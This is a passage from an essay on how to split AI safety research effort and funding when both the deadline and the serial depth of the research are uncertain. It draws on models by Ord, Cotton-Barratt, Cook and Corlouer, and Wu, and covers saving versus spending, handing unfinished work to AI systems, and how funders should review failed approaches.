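The probabilities have also changed since 2015. Cotton-Barratt's soon period ends in 2035 and the later period in 2085. Interpolating Ord's distribution gives each period about a 40% chance, counting from 2026, so the first ratio would be about 1 instead of 0.22. That change alone would make both models favour work aimed at the soon period. But people have since done much work aimed at near deadlines, so the other estimates are out of date too.

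The models also measure difficulty in total effort. If serial time is the limit, the third ratio should compare years instead of resources. Between the middle of the soon period and the middle of the later one, the available time grows from 10 years to 45, a factor of 4.5, while the estimated effort grows by a factor of 10. Replacing 10 with 4.5 and keeping the other original estimates makes soon work only 1.5 times as valuable as later work. A long chain therefore weakens the argument from diminishing returns, because a later deadline increases the available labour by a much larger factor than the available time.

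### Slow research or saved money

Whether to give money now or keep it in a fund depends mostly on whether the available projects have a higher rate of return than the fund. Donors can find projects that do whether they expect a late deadline or a near one. Paying to train researchers, found a field or begin a long project is also an investment, because it yields skills, knowledge and people later. So expecting a late deadline isn't enough of a reason to wait, and a donor who expects a near deadline might even want to keep more cash ready for sudden opportunities.

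Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Over ten years, that rate multiplies its resources by 2.6 to 9.3, while a fund earning 5% a year grows by a factor of 1.6. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of community growth. No movement can outgrow the economy indefinitely, so early spending may only bring forward growth that would have happened later. Money can also go to whatever turns out to matter, while someone who has trained for ten years in one kind of AI safety may not be able to switch.

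In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) calculated when funders should spend and also came out against heavy saving. They tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated actual spending at 3% at most. Their best spending schedules usually did 5% to 15% better than spending only the interest.

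Serial depth strengthens the case for starting research now instead of saving first. Suppose the deadline is 40 years away and the serial time is log-uniform from 2 to 200 years. The serial steps have a 65% chance of finishing in time if research starts now, and a 59% chance if it starts after ten years of saving. If success also requires enough labour, so that each figure is multiplied by the chance of having it, saving is better only if it raises that chance by more than a tenth, for instance from 80% to above 89%.

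But a donor seldom has to make that choice for the whole budget, because a chain usually needs few people at a time. In Soares's toy model, four people can do all the long pieces. Their first ten years take 40 of the 1,000 person-years, so a donor can start them today and save nearly all the rest for work that many people can share.

The difficulty is knowing which four pieces to start, so some of the money should go to finding out which pieces matter.

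### Passing unfinished work to AI

The four-case table assigns no value to slow research when the deadline comes first. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, thinks this is a mistake. If AI systems take over alignment research before the deadline, people can direct them to continue an unfinished line of research. The better people understand it by then, the better they can direct the AI and the less they have to rely on its judgement about what to pursue. His example is the theory of agents and decisions, which human effort alone might not make useful for decades.

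How much earlier human work helps an AI depends on why the AI needs it. If the AI would have taken the same steps 15 times as fast, five years of human progress saves it only four months. The gain is much larger if the AI wouldn't have chosen that direction, or if people need those five years to learn how to tell good results from bad ones. Vladimir_Nesov's argument is mainly about the choice of direction.

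One commenter thought that a short timeline still cuts the usefulness of such research by a factor of about ten, because deep theory takes time away from work on the systems that companies are about to release. With the independent weights used above, slow research is fully useful in the 16% of cases where both chain and deadline are long. Counting a tenth of its value in the 24% of cases with a long chain and a near deadline raises the total from 16% to 18.4%. This small increase wouldn't by itself change many plans.

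Another commenter added that nobody will continue an unfinished agenda unless the people directing the AI take it seriously, so slow research in particular needs a clear explanation of why it matters. A third replied that AI companies will probably keep selling access to models nearly as good as their best, so outsiders could continue the work themselves. That is possible only if the companies still sell this access once their models can do the research, and if the work doesn't need more computing power than outsiders can buy.

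### What failure says about an approach

A planner can revise the split over time, because the distribution changes as researchers succeed or fail. But failure is hard to interpret. If an approach has produced nothing after five years, it may be wrong, or it may be right but the problem is hard.

Wu (2026) models this choice in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*. A researcher has a fixed amount of effort per unit of time and can think of a new approach at a cost. Each approach is independently sound or flawed. A flawed approach never works, while a sound one has a constant hazard rate of success, which is higher if the problem is easy than if it is hard. The researcher doesn't know which approaches are sound or whether the problem is easy or hard.

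When the difficulty is known, the best plan is to work on each approach for the same fixed time, then drop it for good and try a new one. Wu proves that when the difficulty is unknown, the best plan is to alternate between a new approach and the old ones, giving each approach more total effort before adding the next.

One of Wu's numerical examples shows why. Each approach has a 75% chance of being sound, and the problem is equally likely to be hard or easy. A sound approach takes one unit of time on average if the problem is hard and half a unit if it is easy. The researcher works on the first approach for 1.06 units, then on the second for the same time, then on both together until 2.25, and only then starts a third. Bayes' rule gives these beliefs along the way:

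| Situation | Chance the first approach is sound | Chance the problem is hard |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 75% | 50% |
| After the first approach fails for 1.06 units | 41% | 60% |
| After the second also fails for 1.06 units | 43% | 69% |

The second failure makes the first approach look slightly better, because it suggests that the problem is hard and the first approach didn't get enough time. The expected rate of success on the first approach barely changes, from 0.518 to 0.516 per unit of time, because a sound approach to a hard problem is slow. But the expected rate on an untried approach falls from 1.05 to 0.98. Since inventing a new approach also takes work, going back to the old ones becomes the better choice for a while.

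Wu also finds that the researcher should never stop looking for new approaches if even the hard version can be solved, but should eventually stop adding new ones if it is impossible.

In the model, a solution is a single breakthrough, so the model fits one step of a chain better than the whole chain. Earlier success is worth more in the model, but there is no deadline. With a near deadline, a researcher may not have time to return to a slow approach, even if it is probably sound.

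### What a funder should review, and when

Wu's result suggests that a funder should record how much effort each abandoned approach received. When several unrelated approaches have failed, the ones that got the least time are worth revisiting. A funder who judges each project separately would miss this, because the evidence that one approach deserves more time comes from the failure of others.

The funder should also check how many approaches a team has tried. In one version of the model, an investor pays a researcher with a share of the reward for success. The researcher does all the work of thinking of new approaches but gets only part of the reward, and therefore tries too few. Wu finds that the investor should offer a larger share for early success if the difficulty is known. If it isn't, the best share can rise for a time as failures mount, to keep a discouraged researcher exploring.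 Wu assumes that the investor can't observe what the researcher works on. A funder who can observe it could pay for new approaches directly.

Yearly reviews suit urgent work better than patient work. With the log-uniform distribution from 2 to 200 years, the first two years of failure rule out nothing, and each doubling after that rules out another 15% of the original distribution. A problem still open after 20 years has only about a 2% chance of being solved in the next year, so another year of failure is very little evidence. If the reviews came after 4, 8, 16 and 32 years, the funder would learn about as much from each one. The expected deadline can shift whenever AI changes, so the funder should track it separately.

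The four-case table, with independent weights, shows how a review could change a plan:

| What the funder knows | Both short | Short chain, late deadline | Long chain, near deadline | Both long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 36% | 24% | 24% | 16% |
| After 5 years of adequate work, with no solution | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| After 10 years, with no solution and no deadline | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

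For the first five years, urgent research and slow research both make sense. If the problem is still open after that, the chain must be long, and money should move from urgent research to postponement and slow research. If the deadline hasn't come after ten years, only slow research remains. It has 30 years left, and needs only 15 if slow research started at the beginning.

These conclusions hold only if the early work was adequate. If too few people worked on the problem, or they worked on the wrong chain, five years without a solution don't show that the chain is long. The funder should therefore review how many people worked on the problem and which steps they finished, as well as whether they solved it.

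### Objections to spreading effort

One objection is that probability alone isn't enough to decide the split, because people may have more influence in the near-deadline cases. Few others are working on those cases, the risk is higher, and today's researchers know the companies and systems involved. The earlier weights were 36% for the case urgent research addresses and 16% for the case slow research addresses. If urgent research is also twice as effective in its case as slow research is in its own, it is 4.5 times as valuable.

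Forethought partly agrees but finds that the answer depends on the kind of work. Its note compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It suggests that experienced people who can start immediately have the most influence on preventing an AI takeover in the earliest case, and that donors have more influence in the middle case, because few projects could absorb tens of billions of dollars by 2027. It tentatively favours the latest case for work on improving a future in which no takeover happens.

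The note also points out that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. A future without a takeover is about 30% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case on one of the note's two sets of estimates, and about 50% more valuable on the other. If the two cases were equally likely, someone would therefore have to reduce the risk by 30% to 50% more in the 2027 case than in the 2035 case for the 2027 case to be the better target. The authors say they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day, so these figures are weak evidence about the size of the effect, but they are still a good reason to doubt that influence always favours working on the near deadline.

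Spreading effort could also leave every project too small to succeed. If 20 people divide equally among four projects that each need at least ten, all four fail, whereas two projects of ten could both succeed. A model with logarithmic returns leaves out this problem because even the smallest effort in it achieves something. A funder with a small budget should probably choose one or two cases and leave the rest to others. Ord's recommendation is for the whole community's portfolio, and individuals can contribute to that without each working on everything. A long chain may need only a few people at a time, so slow research is often the easiest part of a portfolio to keep at a workable size.

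People can use a wide distribution to justify any plan. They can cite the chance of a late deadline to defend slow theory, or the chance of an early one to defend hiring a hundred engineers. Ord warns against this with the example of a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor shouldn't carry on as if it won't erupt just because the experts think it may not.

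A wide distribution rules out some plans, because it gives every narrow range a low probability. With the log-uniform distribution from 2 to 200 years, a plan that works only if the serial time is between 20 and 25 years has less than a 5% chance of working. Planners can also guard against rationalising by writing down their probabilities and how they will split the budget before they choose projects. If funders give the case for slow research a 16% chance and spend 90% of the budget on it, they need to explain why that money does so much more good there.
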